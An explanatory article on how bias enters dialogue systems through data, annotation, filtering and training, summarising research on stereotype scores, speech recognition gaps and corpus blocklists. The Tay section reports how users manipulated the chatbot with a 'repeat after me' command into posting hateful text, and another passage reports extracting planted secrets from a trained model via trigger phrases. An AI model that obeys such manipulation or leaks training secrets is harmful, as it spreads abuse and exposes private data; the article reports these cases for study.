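# Bias in dialogue systems: how data and training introduce it, and how ethical design guidelines address it

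## How dialogue systems learn, and what counts as bias in them

A dialogue system, also called a chatbot or conversational agent, is a program that converses with people in written or spoken language. Such programs run in phones, cars, loudspeakers and websites. *Ethical issues of conversational agents*, a notice from France's national committee on digital ethics (CNPEN), lists uses including health advice, recruitment, after-sales service and remote training. Most current systems learned to talk from text and speech that some people produced and other people selected, filtered and rated. Any of those steps can favour some groups, dialects or opinions over others. In this field, bias means a systematic difference in how a system portrays, understands or treats people or views, judged unfair against a stated standard. The standard is the main difficulty with this definition, because a good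 deal of research never states it.

### Building a dialogue system

ELIZA, the first well-known chatbot, did not learn from data. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote it at MIT in 1966 to imitate a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords in the user's typing and inserted them into prepared replies. A person can read every rule in a rule-based program like this. *Bias and Fairness in Chatbots*, a survey by Xue, Wang and colleagues (2023), rates the bias of such programs as low and traces it mainly to the development team.

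Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa brought systems with a longer chain of modules into ordinary homes. Speech recognition turns sound into text. An interpretation module identifies what the user wants and which people, places or things the request mentions. A dialogue manager tracks the conversation and selects the next action, which may be to answer, look something up or ask for a missing detail. A generation module puts that action into words, and speech synthesis reads them aloud. An error in one module can affect all the later ones. If speech recognition mistranscribes a user with a strong regional accent, the later modules process the wrong words, even if they work correctly.

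In the mid-2010s, researchers began to replace the chain with a single neural network that mapped the user's words to a reply. They trained it end to end on large collections of exchanges, such as film subtitles or forum threads. Because the network generated the replies itself, no one had read them beforehand. Learning from live users carried a further risk. Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that kept learning from Twitter users after its release in 2016, turned from friendly to abusive so fast that the company shut it down within a day.

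Today's assistants run on large language models, which are neural networks that compute a probability for every possible next piece of text. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 2, an open family of these models whose developers published snapshots from every stage of training. The first and by far the largest stage is pretraining, in which developers run the model over a huge corpus, mostly web pages, and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gradually gets better at predicting the next piece of text. Mid-training continues this process on a smaller and more carefully chosen mix of text.

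Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. For OLMo 2, it began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Next, preference optimisation trained the model to favour whichever of two answers a judge had preferred. The last stage was reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as arithmetic. Many developers also train a reward model to score answers in place of the judges.

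### One question, followed through an assistant

Suppose a user types: "I'm a nurse with ten years' experience and I have an interview for ward manager. What salary should I ask for?" The software adds the company's standing instructions, which the user normally does not see, and splits the whole text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through the network, which computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. Unless the assistant runs a web search, the salary figure comes from patterns stored in the network's parameters during training.

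The figure therefore depends on choices that people made months earlier. Strangers discussed nurses' pay on the web, and most of them never learned that their posts would be used to train a model. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, call them data subjects and count them among the workers behind the system. A developer then chose which sites and languages to collect. Someone also defined a pretraining filter, a word list or classifier that removes text before training, which determined whether an untidy thread on a nurses' forum was good enough to keep.

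Later, raters compared draft answers, deciding, for example, whether a blunt figure was better than a careful "it depends". Ziems and colleagues point out that raters apply the labels, but the values behind them often come from a project manager or a paying client. The developers also chose the objective, the quantity that training is meant to increase. An assistant scored on how cautious it sounds may well answer differently from one scored on how specific it is.

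### The statistical sense and the moral one

In statistics, "bias" is a neutral term. Hovy and Prabhumoye (2021), in *Five sources of bias in natural language processing*, compare it to a prior in Bayesian reasoning, which is the expectation one holds before seeing further evidence. They observe that "That was a sick performance!" means one thing from a teenager and another from an octogenarian. Suppose that nine in ten uses of "sick" in some training text express disgust. The prior odds are then 9 to 1 in favour of disgust, which is a reasonable starting point. Now the user adds a row of clapping-hands emojis, which we also suppose appear 27 times as often with praise as with disgust. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of disgust to praise of 9 to 27, so the new evidence outweighs the prior and the chance that the user meant praise is now 75%.

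For Hovy and Prabhumoye, a system's prior becomes a problem when the system keeps it despite contrary evidence or applies it to people it was not meant for. A system that keeps classifying teenagers' praise as complaint does both. Following Shah and colleagues, they formally define bias as a mismatch between the ideal and actual distributions of labels and user attributes. The actual distribution can be counted, but choosing the ideal one is a moral decision.

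*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) uses the usual division of the harms that bias can cause into allocative and representational. Allocative harm arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly between social groups. Representational harm arises when it portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists.

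The nurse's conversation could produce either kind of harm. Suppose the assistant suggests a lower salary to Maria than to Mark when their questions are otherwise identical (a counterfactual pair). If Maria follows the advice, she loses money, which is an allocative harm. If she asks for a script to practise the interview and the assistant makes the manager "he" and the nurse "she" every time, the harm is representational, because the portrayal repeats a stereotype even though nobody's pay changes.

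Poor service is hard to classify as either representational or allocative harm. Blodgett and colleagues classify differences in performance as representational harm, while Ziems and colleagues treat quality of service as a separate category. In a dialogue system, it seems to fit better under allocative harm, since a caller whom the program cannot understand loses time and perhaps the appointment.

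### Five places where bias gets in

Hovy and Prabhumoye list five sources of bias: data, annotation, input representations, models and research design. They wrote about language technology in general, a year before ChatGPT was released, so their list needs some adapting to how developers build assistants now.

Data is the obvious source of bias. For decades, researchers trained grammar tools on newspaper text from the 1980s and 1990s, written mostly by educated, middle-aged white men. The tools did worse on the language of people under 35 and of ethnic minorities, even at a task as simple as telling nouns from verbs. In an assistant, data bias can enter through the web crawl, the pretraining filter and the example answers used for fine-tuning.

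Annotation means the labels that people attach to text. Careless annotators are a minor problem because they can be detected by collecting several labels per item. It is harder to deal with careful annotators who do not share the writer's norms, since they may all mistake friendly banter for hate speech. A modern assistant depends on such judgements at least twice, when labels are used to train a filter's classifier and when raters compare answers.

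The input representations, also called embeddings, are lists of numbers that stand for words. Training gives similar numbers to words that appear in similar contexts, and so embeddings came to relate "woman" to "homemaker" as they relate "man" to "programmer". Hovy and Prabhumoye concede that researchers dispute such analogy tests, but they find ample other evidence that embeddings pick up social attitudes. They also report that most corrections hide the pattern without removing it. Engineers used to download ready-made embeddings, which they could at least inspect separately. A large language model learns its own embeddings during pretraining, so this source of bias has largely merged with the data and the training objective.

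Models can also exaggerate what the data contain. If 70% of the nurses in a corpus are "she", a system that always picks the most likely pronoun will write "she" 100% of the time. It will also pick a pronoun when the input gives no basis for choosing one. Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she". In an example from Hovy and Prabhumoye, software translating a Turkish sentence about a doctor and a nurse makes the doctor a man and the nurse a woman, without indicating that their genders are unknown. In an assistant, this source of bias covers the choice of objective in every training stage and the rule for picking output tokens.

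Research design comes before every step of building a system. Most research is on English, partly because data and tools for English already exist, and that research then produces more of both. Sometimes the choice of which language varieties to support rests on a crude judgment about who the customers are. Blodgett and colleagues repeat a story from Ruha Benjamin's book *Race After Technology* (2019) about an Apple employee who worked on Siri's recognition of Australian, Singaporean and Indian English. When the employee asked about African American English, the boss replied that Apple products were for the premium market.

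### Harmful to whom, and when

Researchers can know where bias enters a system without having established why it is wrong. Blodgett and colleagues read 146 papers on bias in language technology, all they could find on written text up to May 2020, and sorted each paper's stated motive and proposed technique by type of harm. Thirty papers gave allocative harm as a motive, but only four papers proposed a way to measure or reduce it. About a third gave no apparent moral reasoning and focused mainly on performance, and 16% had vague or missing motives.

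They quote Liu and colleagues (2019), who warn that if systems discriminate in their interactions, "the user experience will be adversely affected". The quoted sentence does not specify whose experience would be affected or how.

Blodgett and colleagues use African American English to show why researchers should explain what makes a bias harmful. Several studies found that language tools perform worse on the dialect and called that racial bias. Others found that toxicity detectors score tweets in it as more offensive, and explained why this matters: platforms may remove the tweets, readers may think worse of the dialect, and speakers may have to change how they write. The two groups of studies report similar-looking gaps, but an engineer needs the reasons to know what a repair has to achieve. Blodgett and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state what behaviour is harmful, how, to whom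 and why, and to work with the communities concerned.

A paper that cites unfair hiring as its motive should not then measure distances between words instead, even though allocative harm is hard to measure without access to a system in use. Measuring a gap is still useful before anyone has a full moral account of it.

*Bias and Fairness in Conversational User Interfaces*, a 2025 workshop proposal by Laban, Hough and colleagues, argues that the search for biased outputs presumes a neutral conversation from which the outputs deviate. In their view, bias also arises between the participants, turn by turn. For example, two people might tell a benefits chatbot that they have lost their jobs and get the same polite sentence in reply. The chatbot then asks one of them about children, which could lead to a further payment, and sends the other a link. No single reply would fail a test for offensive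 or stereotyped language, but the exchange is unfair because only one person got the follow-up question. Laban and colleagues therefore want researchers to separate design-time bias from runtime bias. Roughly, the first comes from what designers fix in advance, such as a default voice, and the second from what develops during the conversation.

The proposal is theoretical and includes no experiment. Its weakest point is perceived fairness. Laban and colleagues note that users may feel unfairly treated by a system that answers every group alike, and may also judge a system fair merely because it confirms their views. It therefore makes sense to ask users whether a system is fair, but not to rely on their answers alone, because a chatbot that flatters them would then pass.

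### The stereotype score

The most widely used measurements in this research are based on much simpler material than a conversation. *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) defined the stereotype score as the percentage of examples in which a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped association than to its opposite. The ideal score is 50%. *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) published 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ only in the words for a group, such as "female astrophysicist" and "male astrophysicist". Workers in the United States wrote the pairs about groups with a history of disadvantage there, so a score of 50% means no overall lean towards American stereotypes, but doesn't measure bias towards Indian or Brazilian ones. The score partly meets Blodgett and colleagues' demand because it identifies the groups and the behaviour, but readers must still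 infer the harm, since users never see the probability a model assigns to an isolated sentence.

Yahia and colleagues give a mild pair from a revised version of the set: "Old people can't learn new tricks" and "Young people can't learn new tricks". A model assigns each sentence a log-probability, a negative number that lies closer to zero the likelier the sentence is. Because long sentences pile up larger negative numbers, Yahia and colleagues divide by length in bytes, which in plain English text means characters. Suppose the model gives −26.4 to the first sentence (33 characters) and −29.4 to the second (35). The results are −0.80 and −0.84. The first is higher, so the pair counts as a preference for the stereotype. Then:

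stereotype score = 100 × (pairs in which the stereotyped sentence wins) ÷ (all pairs)

The revised set has 91 pairs about age. After 20,000 training steps, the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 scored 56% on them, or 51 pairs.

Researchers compute the preference in different ways. Nangia and colleagues score only the words that the two sentences share, given the words that differ, because "John" is more common in text than "Shaniqua" and could raise a sentence's score through frequency alone. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) uses the same pairs but scores only the words that differ. Scores from different methods are not directly comparable, even when they share a name and use the same sentences.

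A model that understood nothing could also reach the ideal 50% by guessing. Nadeem and colleagues therefore added a nonsensical third option to each example, and a language modelling score (lms) for how often the model prefers a meaningful option to the nonsense. With *ss* for the stereotype score, they combine the two:

icat = lms × min(ss, 100 − ss) ÷ 50

A model with a language modeling score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets 90 × 40 ÷ 50 = 72 out of 100. A model that guesses at random gets 50.

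Even the 50% mark is not a fully neutral baseline. In Yahia and colleagues' tables, the same OLMo 2 model scored 34% on age and 21% on religion before training, when its parameters were still random. Such scores would normally suggest a strong bias against stereotypes, but sentence length is probably the cause. An untrained network gives all tokens about equal probability, so dividing by bytes favours the sentence with longer words, such as one with "young" instead of "old".

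## Whose conversations are collected

The causes of a trained model's stereotype score lie in the text and speech it learned from. Most human conversation is spoken in private and never recorded, so developers work with the small part that is recorded. They collect web pages, forum threads, film scripts, voice recordings, and chats that people typed for pay or out of curiosity. Recently they have added text written by other models.

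### Web pages, scripts, paid writers and users

Most of the text comes from web crawls, usually starting with Common Crawl, an archive that adds a new snapshot of the open web every month. Its crawler began with a crowdsourced list of web addresses in 2008 and can only collect pages it can reach from such starting points, so the archive is not a random sample. Ziems and colleagues report that it overrepresents wikis, news sites, blogs and other sites where users post, and that it is heavily skewed towards English. An active minority writes most of the web, and that minority includes a disproportionate number of people from rich, Western, highly educated populations. Crawls also miss conversations that happen only in person, such as nurses discussing pay in a hospital canteen, but may collect hundreds of posts from one nurse who writes about pay every week.

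Most web pages aren't conversations, so researchers who wanted dialogue went to Twitter and Reddit, where strangers type to each other, or to film scripts, where screenwriters invent both sides. They also used technical help channels, such as the one for Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. The people in those channels are polite and stick to the subject, but they all run Linux.

Developers can also ask people to write conversations for them. These writers know what they are contributing to and can be paid, but this approach gives a small group a lot of influence. Crowdworkers wrote the dialogues for the fantasy game LIGHT, for example, and most of the characters are male. More than 13,000 volunteers contributed to OpenAssistant Conversations, a collection in 35 languages that the German non-profit LAION started in 2022. Half of the material is in English and a fifth in German.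 According to Ziems and colleagues, 89.1% of the contributors identified as male, and their median age was 26. An assistant trained on this collection learns mainly what young men interested in AI ask about and how they phrase it.

Chats from a system's own users come closest to showing how people will use it. Chatbot Arena, a public website that began at the University of California, Berkeley, lets visitors talk to two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its conversations cover 96 languages, although the vast majority are in English. People who try an assistant once and give up because it misunderstands them will hardly appear in records of user chats. A company that trains on its users' chats therefore probably learns most from the people it already serves well.

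### What two chatbots learned from Twitter

The classic attempt to trace bias from collected conversations into a chatbot's replies is *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2017), which predates today's assistants. Henderson, Sinha and colleagues ran a classifier for hate speech and offensive language on four collections that researchers commonly used at the time. They then trained two neural chatbots on the Twitter collection and ran the same classifier on the replies. The first chatbot, HRED, has one layer for the words in each message and another for the sequence of messages. The second, VHRED, adds a random element to make the replies more varied.

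| Text | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.63% | 3.63% |
| Reddit Politics | 2.38% | 4.50% |
| Cornell film dialogues | 0.66% | 2.28% |
| Ubuntu help channel | 0.01% | 0.13% |
| HRED replies, beam search | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| VHRED replies, beam search | 0.06% | about 0.40% |
| HRED replies, random sampling | 0.65% | 4.06% |
| VHRED replies, random sampling | 0.47% | 3.60% |

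(For VHRED's offensive replies under beam search, Henderson and colleagues print 0.48%, but their own count of 3,010 replies comes to about 0.40%.)

Beam search and random sampling are two ways of choosing the words of a reply. In beam search, the software keeps a handful of the most probable partial sentences at each step and outputs the most probable complete one. In random sampling, it picks each word at random, weighted by probability. Both methods use the same model parameters. With sampling, HRED's replies were offensive slightly more often than the tweets it had learned from, and nearly twenty times more often than with beam search. This is probably because the most probable reply to almost any message is bland. Beam search therefore hid the offensive language HRED had learned without removing it, and anyone who tested the chatbot only with beam search would have thought it was rarely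 offensive.

The percentages depend on the classifier, which made at least one clear mistake. Linux users talk about "killing" a process when they mean stopping a program, and the classifier labeled this as hate speech. Henderson and colleagues corrected the Ubuntu figures with a script. Such an obvious mistake is much easier to notice than one where a classifier labels a dialect as abuse, as toxicity detectors have done with African American English. Mistakes of that kind could occur often in a collection of tweets. The figures for Twitter and Reddit are best read as rough estimates.

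Henderson and colleagues also scored the collections for biased language on a scale from 0 to 3, using a tool developed for news stories. The averages ran from 0.07 for Ubuntu to 0.16 for the films, but the spread in every collection was more than twice its average, so it is hard to conclude much from the scores.

In a separate experiment, Henderson and colleagues tested whether changing the word embeddings would reduce gender bias. They trained two language models on the same billion-word corpus, one starting from ordinary embeddings and the other from a version that earlier researchers had "debiased" by weakening the link between occupations and gender. Both models then continued sentences from 100 job titles, half stereotypically male and half stereotypically female, with 1,000 samples for each title. Among the gendered words that followed the male jobs, the share of male words was 75.5%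 with ordinary embeddings and 74.4% with debiased ones. For the female jobs, it was 71.5% and 69.6%. The difference was larger for some individual words. After "evangelist", for example, the male share was about 83% with ordinary embeddings and 71% with debiased ones.

The model used mostly male words even for stereotypically female jobs. Presumably the corpus mentions men much more often, and the model relearned this imbalance from the text regardless of the embeddings it started with. Correcting one component does little if the training data stay the same.

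To test how chatbots handle unusual input, Henderson and colleagues took 20 sentences and made 1,000 versions of each with a single character changed. For a chatbot trained on Reddit discussions of films, the altered sentences had an average similarity to the originals of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the replies had a similarity of only 0.67. When a user wrote that "Inside Out" was really funny, the chatbot agreed that it was hilarious. When the user typed "Insde Out", it replied that it hadn't found the film funny. Henderson and colleagues treated this as a robustness problem, but it also matters for fairness if some groups, such as people with dyslexia, misspell words more often.

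In the other experiment, researchers hid ten made-up secrets among 10,000 exchanges from the Ubuntu collection. After training, anyone who typed the right opening phrase could get the matching secret from the model with nearly 100% accuracy, as long as the phrase was unusual enough. This is a reason to be cautious about training on users' own chats, and people who talk in unusual ways may be easier to expose.

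### Tay

Henderson and colleagues trained their chatbots on a fixed collection. Microsoft intended Tay, released on Twitter on 23 March 2016, to keep learning from the people who talked to it. The evidence that hostile users corrupted Tay is weaker than its status as the standard example of such corruption suggests.

Microsoft gave its chatbot Tay the persona of an American woman aged 18 to 24. In a launch statement quoted by Fortune (2016), the company said it had built Tay by "mining relevant public data" and with material from a staff that included improvisational comedians. Microsoft's website described the public data as "modeled, cleaned, and filtered", according to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016). The technology came from XiaoIce, Microsoft's Chinese chatbot. Neff and Nagy (2016), in *Talking to Bots*, explain that both programs could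 store common conversational situations, search them and rank the possible answers.

Within hours of its release, Microsoft's chatbot Tay was praising Hitler and abusing a well-known game designer. Users of the message boards 4chan and 8chan had shared tips for provoking it. The simplest was to type "repeat after me", which made Tay copy whatever followed. Microsoft took it offline after sixteen hours and more than 93,000 tweets, and blamed a "coordinated attack". Sources at the company told BuzzFeed News that Tay had some filters for vulgarity but nothing designed to stop an organised campaign (*How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*).

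It is less clear that the abuse changed the model. BuzzFeed News wrote that Tay had learned from the hate speech, but its only support was a Microsoft researcher's remark before the launch that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it, which describes what the company intended. Quartz's *Microsoft's AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* called it unclear how much Tay had learned, since users had goaded it into many of the remarks or dictated them. The Verge also found that many of the worst tweets, but not all, were copies. When asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered, without anyone dictating the words, that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler". The material for that answer could have come from that day's users or from the public data that Microsoft had collected beforehand. Tay also called feminism a "cancer" and declared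 "i love feminism now" within the same fifteen hours, which looks more like repeating different users than moving steadily towards one view.

Henderson and colleagues, citing Neff and Nagy, state as fact that the slurs had been in the content Tay was trained on. But Neff and Nagy studied 1,000 tweets commenting on Tay to find out whether users saw it as a victim or a threat, and they explicitly did not set out to explain why it became antisocial. They do remark that Tay's learning algorithms replicated Twitter's racism and sexism, but they had no training records to check this against.

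How to prevent another failure like Tay's depends on what caused it. If most of the damage came from sentences users dictated, removing the repeat command would have prevented it. If the public data were at fault, Microsoft needed to clean them better. Checking users' messages before they enter training would be the remedy only if Tay learned from its attackers. Whatever the cause, the setting also mattered. XiaoIce, which Neff and Nagy describe as running on functionally similar code, had 20 million registered users in China and no comparable collapse.

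### Voices that are missing from the recordings

Tay's data contained things that its makers did not want. Data can also cause bias through what they lack, and speech recognition is where researchers have measured this best. They normally use the word error rate:

word error rate = (substituted + deleted + inserted words) ÷ words actually spoken

Suppose a caller says "Book me a doctor for Monday" and doesn't get an appointment because the software transcribes it as "Book me a daughter Monday". The software has substituted one word and deleted another, making two errors in six words, an error rate of 33%.

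The best-known study dates from 2020, when Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial speech recognition systems in the United States and found average error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. According to *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), the gap remained when speakers from both groups said identical phrases. Because differences in vocabulary or grammar could not explain that result, the main cause appeared to be the acoustic model, the part that matches sounds to speech units.

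Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) later examined which sounds cause recognition errors in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, using recordings of people from Washington State reading words in a fixed sentence. Many African American speakers pronounce "pen" and "pin" alike, for example, and a system that relies on the difference between the vowels may choose the wrong word. On average, four commercial systems misrecognised 23% of the words of Mexican American speakers ("ChicanX" in the study), 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, 20% for African American speakers and 15% for white speakers. The study had only four speakers per group and tested the systems as they were in 2022.

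Error rates have since fallen a long way, but the gap remains. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine openly available models. For ethnicity they used Fair-Speech, a collection in which Americans read the same prompted sentences aloud. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any group with all nine models. The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, got 8.45% of Black speakers' words wrong and 2.79% of white speakers' words. Black speakers now face far fewer errors than in 2020, but their error rate is three times that of white speakers, up from not quite twice in the older study, although the systems and recordings differ. Ginjala and colleagues recommend reporting both absolute and relative figures. The oldest model they tested had the smallest relative gap between groups, but only because it performed badly for everyone, getting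 41.6% of Black speakers' words wrong.

The newest recognisers pass the sound into a large language model, which helps choose the words. Ginjala and colleagues did not find that this increased bias by ethnicity, which had been a concern because a model trained mostly on standard written English might "correct" other ways of speaking. Among the reasonably accurate models, the one with the smallest relative gap between ethnic groups used this design.

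Whisper, a widely used family of speech recognisers from OpenAI, generally improves with size, but on Indian-accented English the large version had an error rate of 19.0%, compared with 13.2% for the medium version and 17.6% for the small one. About half of the large version's errors were words that nobody had spoken. It turned "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" into "perhaps we should just go and see what happens", and in other recordings it repeated a phrase over and over. For American and Canadian accents it inserted hardly any words. Fluent invented text is harder to detect than a garbled transcript because it gives a person or program reading it no reason to suspect a mistake.

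Pauses can have a similar effect. When Ginjala and colleagues inserted silence equal to a quarter of each recording's length, the small Whisper model's error rate for African accents rose to 4.2 times its previous level, while the rate for Canadian accents barely changed. People pause when they talk to a machine, so a test on recordings without pauses can miss a gap between accents that users would experience.

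The more recent figures, from Scott and colleagues and from Ginjala and colleagues, come from people reading aloud, and the samples are not always sound. In the Fair-Speech recordings, error rates are higher for people aged 31 to 45 than for any other age group. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) attributes this to poor balancing of the sample, since there is no obvious reason why speech recognition should be less accurate at that age, and notes that some subgroups have too few speakers. Ginjala and colleagues played the same recordings to all nine models, so a quirk of the sample could explain why the models agree. The gap between Black and white speakers is more credible because the older studies found it in other recordings.

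Results for less-studied groups also call for caution. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) examined models that transcribe speech sounds instead of words. In one American collection, error rates were highest for the accents labelled "Latino" and "Asian", while most regional American accents were close to the average or slightly better. Such broad labels group together speakers with very different pronunciation.

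The clearest gaps in speech data are by age. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) reports that recognisers tend to do worse for children and older adults than for middle-aged people, whose speech makes up more of the training data. France's digital ethics committee uses voice data recorded only from adults as an example of this kind of bias. A larger model will not necessarily close these gaps in accuracy. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) warns that they can persist or even widen while the average error rate falls, particularly for people who belong to several poorly covered groups.

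### Dialects and small languages

Written language has similar gaps. The web corpus mC4 covers 101 languages, but it contains 2.7 trillion tokens of English and, by a count that Ziems and colleagues cite, 600,000 tokens of Javanese, a language with tens of millions of speakers. That is 4.5 million English tokens for every Javanese token. Text in the smaller languages also contains more errors and junk. A developer can therefore truthfully say that a model was trained on Javanese when the training data included only about a few novels' worth of it.

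The example conversations used in post-training can widen the gap. More than half of the organisations that build models come from the United States or China, and the collections of example instructions are similarly concentrated. Some developers translate existing examples into other languages. This teaches a model to answer in those languages, but the questions are still the ones the original writers chose. A Javanese speaker might get advice in fluent Javanese that assumes they have an American bank account. For Aya, a multilingual collection from the company Cohere, people wrote some of the instruction templates from scratch, which is slower but avoids part of this problem.

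Dialects are easier to overlook than languages, because a corpus can contain trillions of English words but very little of the English that some people write. Ziems and colleagues cite studies in which language models did worse on non-standard varieties in translation, question answering and conversation. In one study, prompts in these varieties sometimes drew condescending or demeaning replies. Users who write in dialect can therefore receive worse answers, which Ziems and colleagues class as a quality-of-service harm, and ruder ones, which are a representational harm.

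The obvious remedy is to collect more data, and a model probably cannot improve in a language with only 600,000 tokens without it. But the communities who speak these languages may not want a company to take their stories and recordings and sell the result back to them. Ziems and colleagues recommend that communities help create the data and keep a say in what happens to it afterwards. This takes time, and some communities may well refuse.

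### When a model writes the training text

Where human text is scarce or expensive, developers increasingly use text generated by a model. Researchers at Stanford fine-tuned their Alpaca model on instructions generated by GPT-3.5, a larger OpenAI model. Other developers have models paraphrase web pages or write textbooks for pretraining. The model that generates the text acts as a teacher, and the student model trains on that text instead of the human writing the teacher learned from.

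Ziems and colleagues warn that generated text may reproduce the teacher's biases, but they don't measure how much of this bias the student learns. That amount can depend on how developers generate the text. Suppose a teacher gives "she" a probability of 70% and "he" 30% when it writes about a nurse, and the student learns the proportions in its training text exactly. If the software samples words according to their probabilities, about 70% of the generated nurses will be women, and the student will learn the same bias as the teacher.

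Often, though, developers make the output more predictable by favouring the likelier words. One common setting has the effect of squaring the probabilities and rescaling them so that they add up to 100%:

0.7² ÷ (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 84%

The student now writes "she" 84% of the time. If it generates text for a third model with the same setting, the figure rises to about 97%. Both developers preferred safe wording without adding any prejudice of their own, yet the minority case has almost vanished. Beam search similarly narrowed HRED's output, but here the narrowed output also becomes training data for the next model.

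By the same arithmetic, developers can limit the bias by changing the student's training text. If half the text came from the teacher and half from humans, who use "she" for 70% of nurses, the student would use "she" for 77% of nurses instead of 84%. If the text had equal numbers of male and female nurses, the figure would be 50%. Ziems and colleagues recommend a related method, stratified sampling, in which developers select generated examples to match the real distribution of an attribute such as opinion. Balancing and stratified sampling work only for attributes that developers think to count. A developer who balances nurses by gender may not notice that all of them write in standard English, especially if a model removed the dialect when paraphrasing their posts.

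Generated text could also fill gaps, since a model can write any number of conversations for groups that rarely appear in the collected data. But the model has little data about those groups to base the conversations on. Ziems and colleagues cite several studies in which models that played members of a group produced caricatures, and they report that such simulations especially flatten the views of under-represented groups. They therefore want people to review the generated conversations and flag problems before training. Reviewers should probably include members of the simulated group, such as people of about 80 for conversations with 80-year-olds.

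## What filters remove before training

Before training starts, developers discard most of the web text they collect. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto ran a standard cleaning pipeline on a random sample of Common Crawl, and 2.1% of the text was left. Much of the removed text was not in English, and some was boilerplate or spam. But filters also delete useful text, and some groups lose more of it than others. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) reviews 55 technical reports and related papers on language models and sorts the methods for removing harmful text into eight kinds. Developers usually run word lists and classifiers alongside simpler checks on language and layout.

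### Language and layout

A language filter compares the letter sequences in a document with those typical of each language and gives each language a probability. The developer sets the minimum probability a document needs to be kept. C4, a corpus that Google researchers made from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, kept only documents rated at least 0.99 likely to be English. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) later examined what C4's filters had kept and removed.

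A strict language-identification threshold keeps German pages out of an English corpus, but it can also remove pages by people who mix languages. A bilingual family's blog that scores 70% for English and 30% for Spanish falls below the threshold for both. Language identification also works better for English than for most other languages, which helps explain why corpora in smaller languages contain so much junk. In Mohri and colleagues' sample, a looser English filter on its own left 28.2% of the text.

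Layout rules keep text that resembles continuous prose. C4's rules deleted any line that had fewer than three words or did not end in a full stop or similar mark, and any document with fewer than five sentences. This removes menus and buttons, but also a good deal of conversation. For example, the rules would delete a nurse's reply of "38k, London" to a question about pay, because it has only two words and no full stop.

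### Word blocklists

A blocklist filter searches each document for forbidden words and deletes the whole document if it finds one. The filter for the C4 dataset used the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was compiled to keep embarrassing suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. The list includes "sex", so the filter deletes a clinic's registration form that asks for the patient's sex as well as pornography.

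Dodge and colleagues published versions of C4 with and without the blocklist. The blocklist removed less than 8% of the documents, reducing them from 395 million to 365 million, but 21% of the text, which fell from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. On average, the deleted documents were more than three times as long as those that stayed, probably because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word. A long interview or forum thread is more likely to be removed than a short advertisement.

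Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the documents the list had removed into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, containing 31% of the documents, were mainly sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. Of the identity terms they tested, words for sexual orientation had the strongest link with removal. They also read a small sample of removed pages and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

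Dodge and colleagues found that the blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in what they call Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. These percentages are rough because the dialect labels came from a statistical model trained on 60 million tweets and census data. A crude or slangy web page may resemble the tweets that the model linked to Black neighbourhoods, whoever wrote it. Still, labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference. Dodge and colleagues advise against blocklists and class the exclusion as an allocative harm because they expect models trained on the remaining text to work worse for the people whose writing was removed, though they did not train models to test this.

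A blocklist also leaves much bias in place. In the cleaned C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% in paragraphs mentioning "Arab". A question-answering model whose pretraining had included C4 showed the same bias when it had to choose which of two people was, for example, the bad driver. Dodge and colleagues do not claim to have proved that the corpus caused the model's bias. A blocklist cannot correct an imbalance spread over thousands of paragraphs that may each be inoffensive.

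### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier learns from labelled examples, so its output can depend on more than single words. Few companies describe theirs in detail, but the Swiss developers of Apertus, an open language model from 2025, published their whole data pipeline. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues report in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (2025) that the model was trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the text in languages other than English.

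The Apertus team first removed text from websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, which cost about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the others. They replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with neutral markers. Then came the toxicity filter, which they built in four steps:

1. They took texts that carried toxicity scores for five kinds of harm: bias about race and origin, about gender and sexuality, about religion and about ability, and violence or abuse. Because toxic examples were scarce, they counted a text as toxic if its total score was above zero.
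2. They added an equal number of harmless texts, so that the classifier could not do well by calling everything harmless.
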